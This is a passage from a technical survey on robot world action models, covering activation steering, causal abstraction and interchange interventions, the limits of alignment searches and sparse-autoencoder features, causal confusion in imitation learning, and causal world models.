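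They first record activations from pairs of good and bad runs at each layer and denoising step, and keep the 64 directions that best describe the differences. Within these 64 dimensions, they compute the average difference and scale it to a vector v of length 1. If z is the current activation in the same space, its error is

error = target strength − v · z.

Next, they approximate each layer by a linear function, which predicts how a small change will affect the following layers. This approximation was accurate in their tests. The controller then chooses corrections at all layers to minimise

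the sum over layers of (Q × error² + R × correction²),

where Q and R set the relative cost of a remaining error and of a large edit. The solution can be computed in advance as a set of multipliers. At run time, the controller measures the error at each layer and applies the multiplier for that layer. R increases for later action chunks, so the steering fades as the robot proceeds.

For a single layer that passes changes on unmodified, with an error of 4 and Q and R both 1, the best correction is 2. This leaves an error of 2 and a total penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Removing the whole error would give a penalty of 16. If the error is 0, the best correction is 0, whereas a fixed vector of size 2 would overshoot by 2. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller also acts only when needed, but it corrects one layer without accounting for how later layers will transform the edit.

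The table shows average success on the long LIBERO tasks with each disturbance. The prompt baseline splits the instruction into subtasks.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Changed prompt | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, camera | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos Policy, gripper | 61.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos Policy, noise | 26.7% | 0.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
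| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% | – | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% | – | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% | – | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% | – | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% | – | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The improvements against noise in Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT are large. WA-LQR's improvements for the camera and gripper in Cosmos Policy are only a little over twice their standard error, and its changes in LingBot-VA are within the margin of error. The fixed vector made LingBot-VA clearly worse against noise, lowering its success by 21 points. The fixed vector did best against noise in Cosmos Policy, but its 67.3% success rate comes from the best of eight strengths tried on the same five tasks. Success fell to 33% at 1.5 times that strength and to 0% at twice that strength.

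Across tasks and models, steering tended to help more when hinge loss was lower, so separability seems useful for deciding where to try it. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to LingBot-VA, because the researchers steered groups of tasks whose activations had a similar structure in Cosmos Policy, having found no such groups in LingBot-VA. Without steering, LingBot-VA was also much less affected by noise than Cosmos Policy. A network that filters out noise early would have little left to separate or correct, so low separability isn't necessarily a defect.

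### Does the imagined future guide the action?

In Cosmos Policy, Hong and colleagues edited everything except the action tokens, so the arm's behaviour must depend on some of the other tokens. Those tokens include the model's prediction of the future, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, tested this effect directly by training matched pairs of policies that differed in whether the action tokens could attend to the generated future. Success was about 15 to 16 points higher for the policies that could do so on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions, but 2 to 4 points lower on familiar tasks with a simulated humanoid.

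Tang and colleagues then altered the generated future while the trained policies were running. Mixing it with noise changed the actions by less than 1% and did not substantially affect success. Swapping its two time slots changed the actions by 2% on the familiar tasks and by 13% to 14% under changed conditions, where success fell by 24% to 32%. They conclude that the policies depend on the order of events in the generated future but not on its exact content.

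The swap shows that the imagined future affects the action, but the noise test is weak evidence that its content is unimportant. Even at the highest strength, the mixture was only half noise. If the noise has the same variance as the original, the mixture still has a correlation of 0.71 with the original and retains much of its content. A stronger test would insert an imagined future in which the robot picks up the ketchup instead of the soup, and check whether the arm goes to the ketchup.

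The imagined future may matter more at some stages of a task than at others. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five long tasks on a physical robot, with 100 trials each. A larger share of failures occurred while the robot was searching for or approaching an object when the action tokens had no access to the imagined future, and a larger share occurred during contact when they had access. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each stage failed. In a second test, the researchers disturbed different parts of the imagined future. Searching and approaching were more sensitive to changes in the middle and distant parts, while grasping and placing were more sensitive to changes in the near future.

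The action can also influence the predicted future. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) reports that disturbing the action tokens changed the predicted future. A WAM's video can therefore match its movements because the network predicts the result of an action it has already largely chosen.

Learning to predict can also help a policy that makes no predictions at run time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes a controlled comparison with FastWAM in which removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than skipping it at run time. In Tang and colleagues' tests, adding video generation to ordinary imitation training raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 78.0% to 81.2%, and by about 13 points when the camera moved. Adding video generation did not help when the layout or the robot's starting position changed, and it lowered success on familiar tasks.

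The video task may help because it pushes the network to learn something that imitation alone would not. The weight changes that improve video prediction were nearly at right angles to those that improve imitation. The pattern of gains suggests that the network mostly learns robustness to changes in appearance. Training the policy to predict the result of a given action, which is closer to a world model in the predictive sense, brought only a marginal gain.

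### When the video and the action disagree

If a WAM's video shows what its actions will do, a mismatch between the video and reality should be a sign that the task is going wrong. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao et al., 2026) compared predicted images with the images that followed when the robot carried out its actions. How closely they matched distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77 in Cosmos Policy and 0.88 in LingBot-VA. These figures cover only tasks where successful episodes had the better match on average. On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed episodes matched better, because the arm had stalled and a motionless scene is easy to predict.

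*GreenWAM* (2026) reports that success depended on accurate prediction far more in randomised scenes than in familiar ones. In one failure in a familiar scene, the model correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, and the robot still placed them in that order. Accurate prediction can't prevent this kind of failure unless something in the policy rejects bad predicted outcomes.

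A WAM can also generate a plausible video of the task while the robot moves wrongly. In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in a humanoid robot. They replaced the video network's activations one patch at a time and measured how much the action changed. In one example, the most influential patch was on a person in the background, not where the hand met the object. They rescaled each map of these effects to the same range, so even the most influential patch may have had only a small effect.

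The action network in this robot uses activations from a single pass of the video network on pure noise, rather than the finished video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists this design separately from joint and sequential generation. Producing the video that people inspect therefore takes further computation, which doesn't affect the action. When Qiu and colleagues trained the video network's activations to resemble those of DINOv2, an image encoder that groups similar objects and surfaces more cleanly, the success rate rose from 34% to 80%. This suggests that the information needed for action was hard for the action network to extract from the original activations.

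Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, found a similar gap in a WAM that generates video and actions together. During training, it learned to generate video of a task being completed before it could generate actions that would complete it. They used a separate world model to predict the outcome of its actions, then trained only the action part to bring the predicted outcome closer to the generated video. On four tasks with a physical arm, average success rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The training also rewarded similarity to a picture of the finished task, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to matching the generated video.

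The second world model could also be wrong. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a world model that showed a robot lifting a milk carton even though its instruction specified that the lift would fail. If the second world model has the same bias, it would make bad actions look successful, so Qiao and colleagues may have underestimated the gap.

A robot can fail even when its movements exactly match the future it imagines. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes cases where the imagined video shows the gripper holding an object above its target without ever letting go, and the arm does the same. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) generated videos of unfamiliar tasks with two video models and recovered the actions from them, so the imagined future determined the movement. The robot succeeded in at most 0.4% of LIBERO trials. The videos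 often showed a gripper with physically impossible fingers, which led to wrong gripper poses.

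## When does an intervention show that a network uses a variable?

Swapping the time slots of a WAM's imagined future changes the robot's actions, but this does not show what information the action tokens use from that future. Most interventions on a network have a similar limitation.

A probe can show that an activation encodes a variable, such as the position of a soup can, and a patch can show that changing the activation changes where a robot arm goes. A stronger claim is that the network uses the position in a specified way, for example by locating the named object and then moving the gripper there. This claim predicts what the arm will do after each edit, not just that its movement will change.

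*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses similar criteria for when part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong about the property. For example, if an edit sets the network's internal position for a can to 22 cm while the can is at 17 cm, the gripper should close at 22 cm.

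### Comparing a network with a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its causes. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a model correctly describes a more detailed system, such as a neural network. Roughly, every intervention on the causal model must have the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible causal model has a variable for each pair, representing whether its objects match, and outputs "yes" when the two variables are equal.

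To test the causal model, a researcher aligns each of its variables with part of the network's activations and runs the network on a base input and a source input. An interchange intervention replaces one part of the base activations with the corresponding part from the source run. Suppose only the first pair matches in the base, so the correct answer is "no", and only the second pair matches in the source. Inserting the source's value for the first pair sets both variables to "doesn't match", so the causal model's answer changes to "yes". If the network works in the same way, its answer should also change to "yes".

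In a network trained on this task, no group of neurons behaved like these variables, but some directions in activation space did. The researcher therefore rotates the activations, swaps the coordinates that stand for the variable, and rotates back:

new activation = R⁻¹((I − D)R h_base + D R h_source),

where R is the rotation, I leaves a vector unchanged, and D keeps only the coordinates to be swapped. For example, let the rotated axes be (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A base activation of (3, 4) has the coordinates (5, 0), and a source activation of (−7, −1) has (−5, 5). Swapping the first coordinate gives (−5, 0), which is (−3, −4) on the original axes. Both original numbers have changed, although the researcher swapped only one variable.

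Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation R by gradient descent so that the swaps produce the outputs the causal model predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this score to measure how closely a causal model approximates a network.

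### When the soup is always on the left

Suppose the soup is on the left and the ketchup is on the right in every training scene. "Go to the soup" and "go left" then produce the same movements, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which rule the policy has learned.

A researcher finds a group of activations that depends on the instruction. These activations might encode the identity of the requested object, which later layers use to find it in the image. They might instead encode the object's current position, or its position in training. The table shows where the arm should go under each possibility when the researcher inserts these activations from the source run into the run on the base scene. The two objects are always on opposite sides.

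| Source run | Base run | If they hold identity | If they hold current place | If they hold training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup requested, soup on the left | Ketchup requested, ketchup on the right | Left | Left | Left |
| Soup requested, soup on the left | Ketchup requested, ketchup on the left | Right | Left | Left |
| Soup requested, soup on the right | Soup requested, soup on the left | Left | Right | Left |

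A swap between two training layouts sends the arm left whether the activations hold the requested object's identity, its current place, or its training place. The swap still shows whether these activations matter at all, because without it the arm would go right. If the objects have changed sides in the base scene, the arm goes right only if the activations hold identity. If they have changed sides in the source scene and both runs request the soup, the arm goes right only if the activations hold the soup's current place. If the arm goes left after all three swaps, it is following the training place.

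High overall accuracy can hide the difference. If 90 of 100 swaps use only training layouts, a network that stores training places will match the "go to the soup" model on at least those 90.

The patching experiments in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* followed this logic. The experiments required several kinds of input pair, because inserting image tokens from a scene with a different layout can redirect the arm just as inserting a different object's name can. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used similar pairs to study how models look up an object in a written list. A model trained only on text relied mostly on the object's position in the list, while one also trained on images relied mostly on the content of the question.

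Steering a single learned feature can't show whether a network uses an object's identity or its place if the feature mixes the two. Suppose one number in an activation is +1 for soup and −1 for ketchup, and another is +1 for left and −1 for right. In training, soup is always on the left and ketchup on the right, so the activation is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A sparse autoencoder will favour representing (1, 1) with one diagonal feature, which has a sparsity penalty of 1.41, over two separate features, which have a total penalty of 2.

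Adding (2, 2) to a ketchup activation gives (1, 1), and the arm goes left whichever number the later layers use. If the ketchup is on the left and the soup on the right, the same edit changes (−1, 1) to (1, 3), which means both "soup" and "left". The arm's movement then shows which number determines where it goes when the two conflict. It doesn't show that the feature stands for the soup or for the left side, because the feature contains both.

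To find two separate directions, the researcher needs scenes with the soup on the right, where the activation is (1, −1). *Who Is Left of Whom?* isolates location by subtracting each object's average activation, but that wouldn't help with the training scenes alone. The soup's average would be (1, 1), so subtracting it would remove the soup's location along with its identity.

An object's identity and position may also be linked in a network's normal computation. According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), VLMs use an object's position as an index that ties its features together, and separate attention heads compute the position and retrieve the features. A feature for "the object on the left" could therefore be part of that computation rather than a result of narrow training data.

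### Edits that create unusual activations

Swapping part of an activation can produce a combination that no real input would. Suppose two numbers always lie within a circle of radius 1 in normal runs. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that such a swap can leave the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates. They also found that activations in language models left the normal region after steering with average differences, inserting SAE reconstructions, and swapping with DAS.

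An unusual activation is harmless if its unusual part doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v to h has no effect when Wv = 0. But an edit might switch on neurons that are inactive in normal runs, and these could produce the predicted answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. Such an edit would still support the claim that a direction can control the robot arm, but not that the network normally uses this direction.

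Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

max(0, u · x − b),

where x is a layer's input, u is a fixed direction, and the threshold b is higher than u · x on any of the test prompts. The units therefore stay at zero unless an edit pushes the activations beyond their usual range. After each successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

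DAS tended to find hidden pathways when they were available. In a pronoun task, where the model chooses between "he" and "she", most types of planted pathway supplied the larger part of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In a task about singular and plural verbs, this share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones did not expose the false successes. In the pronoun task, the edited activations in false successes tended to be closer to normal than those in genuine successes.

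Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron's activation to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This identified false successes well, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only their combination was unusual.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that used in-range pathways. When the researchers barred DAS from the direction it would normally use, about 30% of its successes on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion. In GPT-2, nearly all of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied on the planted pathways. Penalising unusual activity in later layers during the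 search reduced that share to under 5%.

Inserting a whole activation from a real run reduces the risk. But a whole activation usually carries the object, its position and the gripper's state together, so the swap can't show which the later layers use. Isolating one variable requires a partial swap, which is more likely to create an unusual combination.

### Alignments that can find anything

Researchers can also credit the network with a computation that the alignment itself performs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted nonlinear alignments, almost any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's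 steps.

Under these assumptions, an activation identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm requires, and produce an activation that leads to the required output. Every swap then succeeds, even if the network itself never computes the variable.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that can't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm tested had a single variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, its interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in language models with random weights, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training.

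Geiger and colleagues respond that such a network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher reliable control over it. But they think a good explanation must also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the same procedure should work for pairs of arrows. Likewise, an alignment fitted on soup and ketchup should predict what happens when a researcher swaps in the activations for a mug. Geiger and colleagues compare the result to theorems such as Richens and Everitt's, which guarantee that a capable agent has some internal structure but don't limit how complicated the mapping to that structure can be.

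Another response is to allow only linear alignments. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the language model was fully trained. But a linear map could miss information that some networks store nonlinearly. Researchers have found this kind of storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed with two-digit addition that linear maps can also produce false matches. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a network has a variable for the carry, inserting its value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rotation failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded.

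The following example shows how a map can succeed without a real carry variable. Suppose c is +1 after a carry and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. A second number, s, is normally 0, and later layers add 10 to the answer if s is 2 and subtract 10 if it is −2. The map uses the coordinates

u = c and w = s − c.

For 27 + 64, u is 1 and w is −1. Replacing u with −1 from the other sum while keeping w fixed gives s = w + u = −2, and the answer falls by 10. The reverse swap raises 29 to 39. Every swap gives the predicted result, even though c plays no part in normal addition, because the map has connected a direction that reflects the input to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

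In Llama, removing the two dimensions found with the map lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Accuracy therefore seems to depend little on the two dimensions found with the map, although other components may have compensated.

Researchers disagree about when such a match is spurious. *Parasite Features* recounts an earlier dispute over swaps that use directions ignored by later layers. Makelov and colleagues considered these swaps misleading, while Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can lie partly along such directions. *Parasite Features* instead attributes spurious matches to maps that combine two directions the network uses independently. The study also found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was plural, although English has no such rule.

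### Damage and backups

Removing an activation shows whether later layers depend on it, but not which information in it they use. Suppose an activation contains the can's position and a constant that all later layers rely on. Setting the activation to zero would make the arm fail even if no later layer used the position. The removal test in *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* showed that the subspace for motion direction is important, but replacing "left" with "right" in that subspace and getting the corresponding prediction would be better evidence of how the model uses it.

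Backup components can also hide an activation's importance, as second routes did in the attention knockouts on VLMs, which makes it hard to tell whether an SAE feature is necessary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to just one word, such as "soup". They subtracted each feature's activation times its decoder vector and measured how much the language model's score for that word changed.

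In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of one model with one type of SAE, removing the tested features lowered the score significantly more than removing control features of similar strength. The effects were often small, though. The average drop for nouns was 0.063, which reduces a word's odds by about 6% if the other scores stay the same. Removing features in late layers tended to change the output directly, while removing those in early layers disrupted the following layers more.

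The result also depended on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the drop was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one type of SAE and 18 of 25 with another. With a third type, tested in Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, removing a feature barely changed the word's rank at that layer in 96% to 98% of cases. Other features probably carried much of the same information. The type of SAE may not be the only reason these results differ from Gemma's, because the language models are also different.

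Cho and colleagues tested only language models and chose the features whose meaning is easiest to check. A feature named "gripper near object" is harder to match between two SAEs, so researchers have even less reason to assume that it will be important in one because it is important in the other.

### What a convincing study needs

In a study of the soup policy, a swap should have a larger or more specific effect than random edits of the same size at the same layer and tokens. Cho and colleagues matched their controls only to within a factor of two in feature strength.

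When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed directions in the instructions given to GR00T N1.7, the effect was large even though the overall arrangement of the activations changed comparatively little. A control for such a small change has to be equally small.

Random directions are too easy a comparison for an alignment found by DAS, because DAS searches through many directions for one that works. The researcher should also run the same search on a copy of the policy with random weights, and on the trained policy with a causal model known to be wrong, such as one in which the colour of the table decides whether the arm goes left. If these searches score nearly as well, the original score is weak evidence that the policy uses the variable.

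The test scenes should contain objects and layouts that were not used to fit the alignment, including layouts with the soup on the right. Researchers should report accuracy separately for scenes where "go to the soup" and "go left" predict different movements. Otherwise, easy cases could account for most of the score.

The edited policy also has to control the robot through whole episodes, because a change in the next predicted movement doesn't show that the arm reaches the right object. The swap should happen at a layer early enough for later layers to combine it with the current image, unlike the injections into π0.5's last two layers.

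An object's identity is easier to swap during a rollout than its position, because the requested object stays the same throughout the episode. If the swap changes "soup" to "ketchup", the gripper should close on the ketchup wherever it stands, and the rest of the movement should remain normal. If the network stores a can's position relative to the gripper, the correct value changes with every movement. For example, if a swap sets the can's position to 10 cm to the left and the arm then moves 4 cm to the left, the value should now be 6 cm, and repeating 10 cm would send the arm too far. The researcher therefore has to update the value at each step or edit only the start of the episode.

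## What would a causal model of the environment add?

A researcher who updates a can's position after each movement of the robot's arm has to know how those movements affect the can. This knowledge concerns causes in the robot's surroundings, whereas causal abstraction concerns causes inside the network. A causal model of the surroundings includes variables such as a can's weight and whether it slips, and we can ask whether a robot has learned anything like it.

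### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, write it for a robot as

next state = f(state, action, u), observation = g(state, v),

where u covers unobserved influences on the next state, such as grease on a can, and v is noise in the camera. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged.

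Consider a model with three variables: whether a can is full, whether the lift is fast, and whether the can slips. Half the cans are full. The people who demonstrate the task lift 90% of full cans slowly, but only 10% of empty ones. A can slips if

u < 0.1 + 0.4 × full + 0.2 × fast,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and "full" and "fast" are 1 if true and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Slow lift | Fast lift |
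|---|---|---|
| How often do cans slip in the demonstrations? | 46% | 34% |
| How often would cans slip if the robot lifted all of them this way? | 30% | 50% |

Slow lifts look worse in the recordings because the demonstrators mostly use them for full cans. The first row gives the probability of slipping given a slow lift, P(slip | slow). The second row gives P(slip | do(slow)), where "do" means someone sets the speed regardless of the can.

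A counterfactual question is about one particular event, such as whether a full can that slipped when the robot lifted it fast would also have slipped in a slow lift. The slip shows that u was below 0.7, and a full can slips in a slow lift if u is below 0.5, so the probability is 0.5/0.7 = 71%. This assumes that the same u applies to both lifts. If slow and fast lifts depended on independent random numbers, the table would be the same but the answer would be 50%. Even unlimited experiments on lifting speed therefore can't settle the counterfactual without an assumption about the noise.

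A world model's transition function p(z′ | z, a) may answer only the first question, not the "do" question. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) lists the conditions under which the function gives the effect of an action. Every action must have some chance of occurring in every state, and the actions in the data must either be random or share no hidden cause with the outcome. If the latent state leaves out whether the can is full, a world model trained on these demonstrations will predict better results for fast lifts, and a robot that plans with it will drop 50% of the cans instead of 30%. Yu and Inamura treat every action the robot executes as an intervention. That is reasonable for actions the robot chooses itself, but not for recordings in which a person chose the action for a reason the model has no information about.

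### Braking because the brake light is on

Policies that learn by imitation can make a similar mistake about what causes the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers who have just braked usually keep braking, so the light predicts the next action very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never start braking. If the dashboard were covered during training, the network would have to learn when to brake from the view of the road.

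The real cause of both the braking and the light is a hazard on the road, such as a pedestrian. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives this another name, the latching problem, because the policy latches on to traces of earlier actions.

Testing the network on unseen recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking also occur together there. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared a network that received the car's past positions with one that didn't. The network with past positions had a lower prediction error on unseen recordings (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove little more than half as far and had an average of 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, and the experiment doesn't show which input misled the network, but causal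 confusion would produce this combination of better predictions and worse driving.

More recordings of the same kind may not help. If the light and the hazard agree in all of a million frames, both rules fit every frame. The right rule fits better in frames where they disagree, such as when braking starts, but these frames are rare and have little effect on the average error. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of some policies, for example as a small number on the screen of Pong. These policies needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never did. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related result in which some robots that learned a reward from people's comparisons of movements learned the wrong one, even from large numbers of comparisons.

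Interventions separate the two rules. de Haan and colleagues trained one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, and told it which ones were hidden. The network thus contains a policy for every subset of the inputs. They then ran some of these policies and fitted

total reward ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …,

where G is 1 for a visible input and 0 for a hidden one. Suppose the policy earns 10 when it sees only the pedestrian, 2 when it sees both the pedestrian and the light, and 0 otherwise. The fit gives a weight of 6 to the pedestrian and −4 to the light, so the final policy uses the pedestrian and ignores the light.

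In MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this procedure found the right inputs and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. It also helped in three Atari games. Asking an expert what to do in selected states worked in the two simpler tasks but not in the games.

The procedure needs inputs that each stand for one thing. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to train a separate network to compress each picture into 30 to 50 numbers.

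### Causal confusion in robot arms

π0.5's habit of reaching for an object's old place has a similar origin, since the instruction and the place go together in its demonstrations. Another case comes from a physical robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were associated with a white background in the demonstrations, and the policy often pulled horizontally whenever the background was white, so the upper book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials.

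A method that compared failed with successful states attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them but didn't cause the policy's choice. Another method, Cupid, traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Success rose to 84% after the researchers used this finding to rebalance the data.

Researchers can also look for such mistakes by intervening on the policy's input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, mask parts of the image and measure how much the predicted action changes. They report that the share of this influence from irrelevant parts of the image predicts how well a policy generalises. *CofactVLA* (2026) models a familiar layout or a prominent object as a confounder that overrides the instruction, and compares the policy's output with and without the instruction. Such what-if questions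 are easier to answer about a network than about the world, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same image with the same noise.

### An agent that copes with every change

Hiding the brake light removes one false cause. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success.

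In this setting, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value or moving an object 10 cm to the right. A mixture applies one of several local interventions, each with a certain probability. The agent is told which change has occurred but can't train in the changed environment. Its regret δ is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

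The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot watches someone lift a full can fast and bets on whether it will slip, which happens 70% of the time. An experimenter leaves the can alone with probability q and otherwise clamps it so that it can't slip. The chance of a slip is then 0.7q. A perfect robot bets on a slip when this chance is above 50%, so it changes its bet at q = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. Someone who sees only the bets can reverse the calculation and get 0.5/0.71 ≈ 70%.

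A similar test with an empty can gives 30%. The two tests differ only in the can's contents, so the contents must affect slipping. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a calculation of this kind. The procedure then moves back to the causes of these causes, until it has covered every variable that influences the utility.

If the agent is optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities exactly. If its regret is bounded by a small δ, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions. Their theorem concerns a single goal in many altered environments, while the theorem on general agents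 concerns many goals in one environment.

Several assumptions limit the result:

- Some change to the environment must alter the best decision. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and know nothing.
- The theorem covers "almost all" environments. It leaves out finely tuned ones, such as an environment where a variable changes only how much another one varies and never the expected utility.
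- The agent must cope with changes to all the relevant variables, including ones it can't observe.
- The decision must not affect the environment. A bet on a slip meets this condition, but choosing how fast to lift does not.

The last assumption excludes nearly everything a robot does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change the environment, including agents that see only part of it. The earlier, short version of the paper requires the agent to be optimal. It also assumes that the variables the action directly affects are known, and it doesn't recover their probabilities. If the robot chooses the lifting speed, slipping is such a variable, so the method in that version wouldn't recover the probability of slipping, which an engineer most wants to know.

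Current robot policies don't meet the main condition, since moving an object by 20 cm makes many of them fail. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much of it.

The theorem also implies that if the data fit two causal models that require different decisions after a change, no training method can guarantee good decisions in both cases. A driving policy has this problem when the hazard and the brake light never appear separately in its training data, unless its designers add an assumption or an experiment.

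### When data determine the variables

In these examples, someone had already chosen "full" and "slips" as the variables. A robot receives pixels, so it has to find the variables as well as the relations between them. Kori and Russo include both tasks in their definition of a causal world model. In their example, a robot pushes a red block and a blue block around a table.

1. An inference model turns the picture into entities, such as the blocks and the gripper, with attributes such as position and speed. It adds relations, such as "the red block leans on the blue block".
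2. A transition model predicts the entities and relations after an action.
3. A prediction model turns the result back into a picture.
4. A utility function scores actions and states by the robot's goal.

This definition is stricter than the usual one, under which Dreamer's unlabelled latent state qualifies. Kori and Russo offer it as a framework, without an algorithm or experiments, and they assume the model has access to every relevant common cause.

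A part of a model is identifiable if the data determine it. In the strictest sense, any two candidate models W₁ and W₂ that predict the same data must be identical:

P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ = W₂.

This requirement is too strict, because two models could store the red and blue blocks in different orders and still make the same predictions and decisions. Kori and Russo therefore require only that W₁ and W₂ be equivalent for the intended use. The table lists three parts of a causal world model and what can remain undetermined in each.

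| Part | What can remain undetermined |
|---|---|
| Entities | Their order |
| Latent state | A reversible linear mixture of its numbers, plus a constant; under stronger assumptions, only their order, scale and zero point |
| Causal graph, without interventions | The direction of some arrows |

The second row is the most awkward for interpretability. If a block is at (3, 1), a model that stores the sum and difference of the coordinates, (4, 2), has the same information. A linear probe would recover the position from either pair, but someone who read the 4 as the horizontal position would be wrong.

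Actions can remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose one action moves only a can, at position c, and another moves only a drawer, at position d. Either action changes both numbers in a model that stores c + d and c − d, but only one number in a model that stores c and d. This is a reason to prefer the second model.

BISCUIT (Lippe et al., 2023) uses this idea to learn from videos of an agent acting. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), BISCUIT assumes that at each step the agent either does or doesn't interact with each causal variable. A small network predicts these interactions from the action and the previous frame, so nobody has to label them. An encoder learns to store each variable in its own set of numbers. Under the method's assumptions, the causal variables are identifiable.

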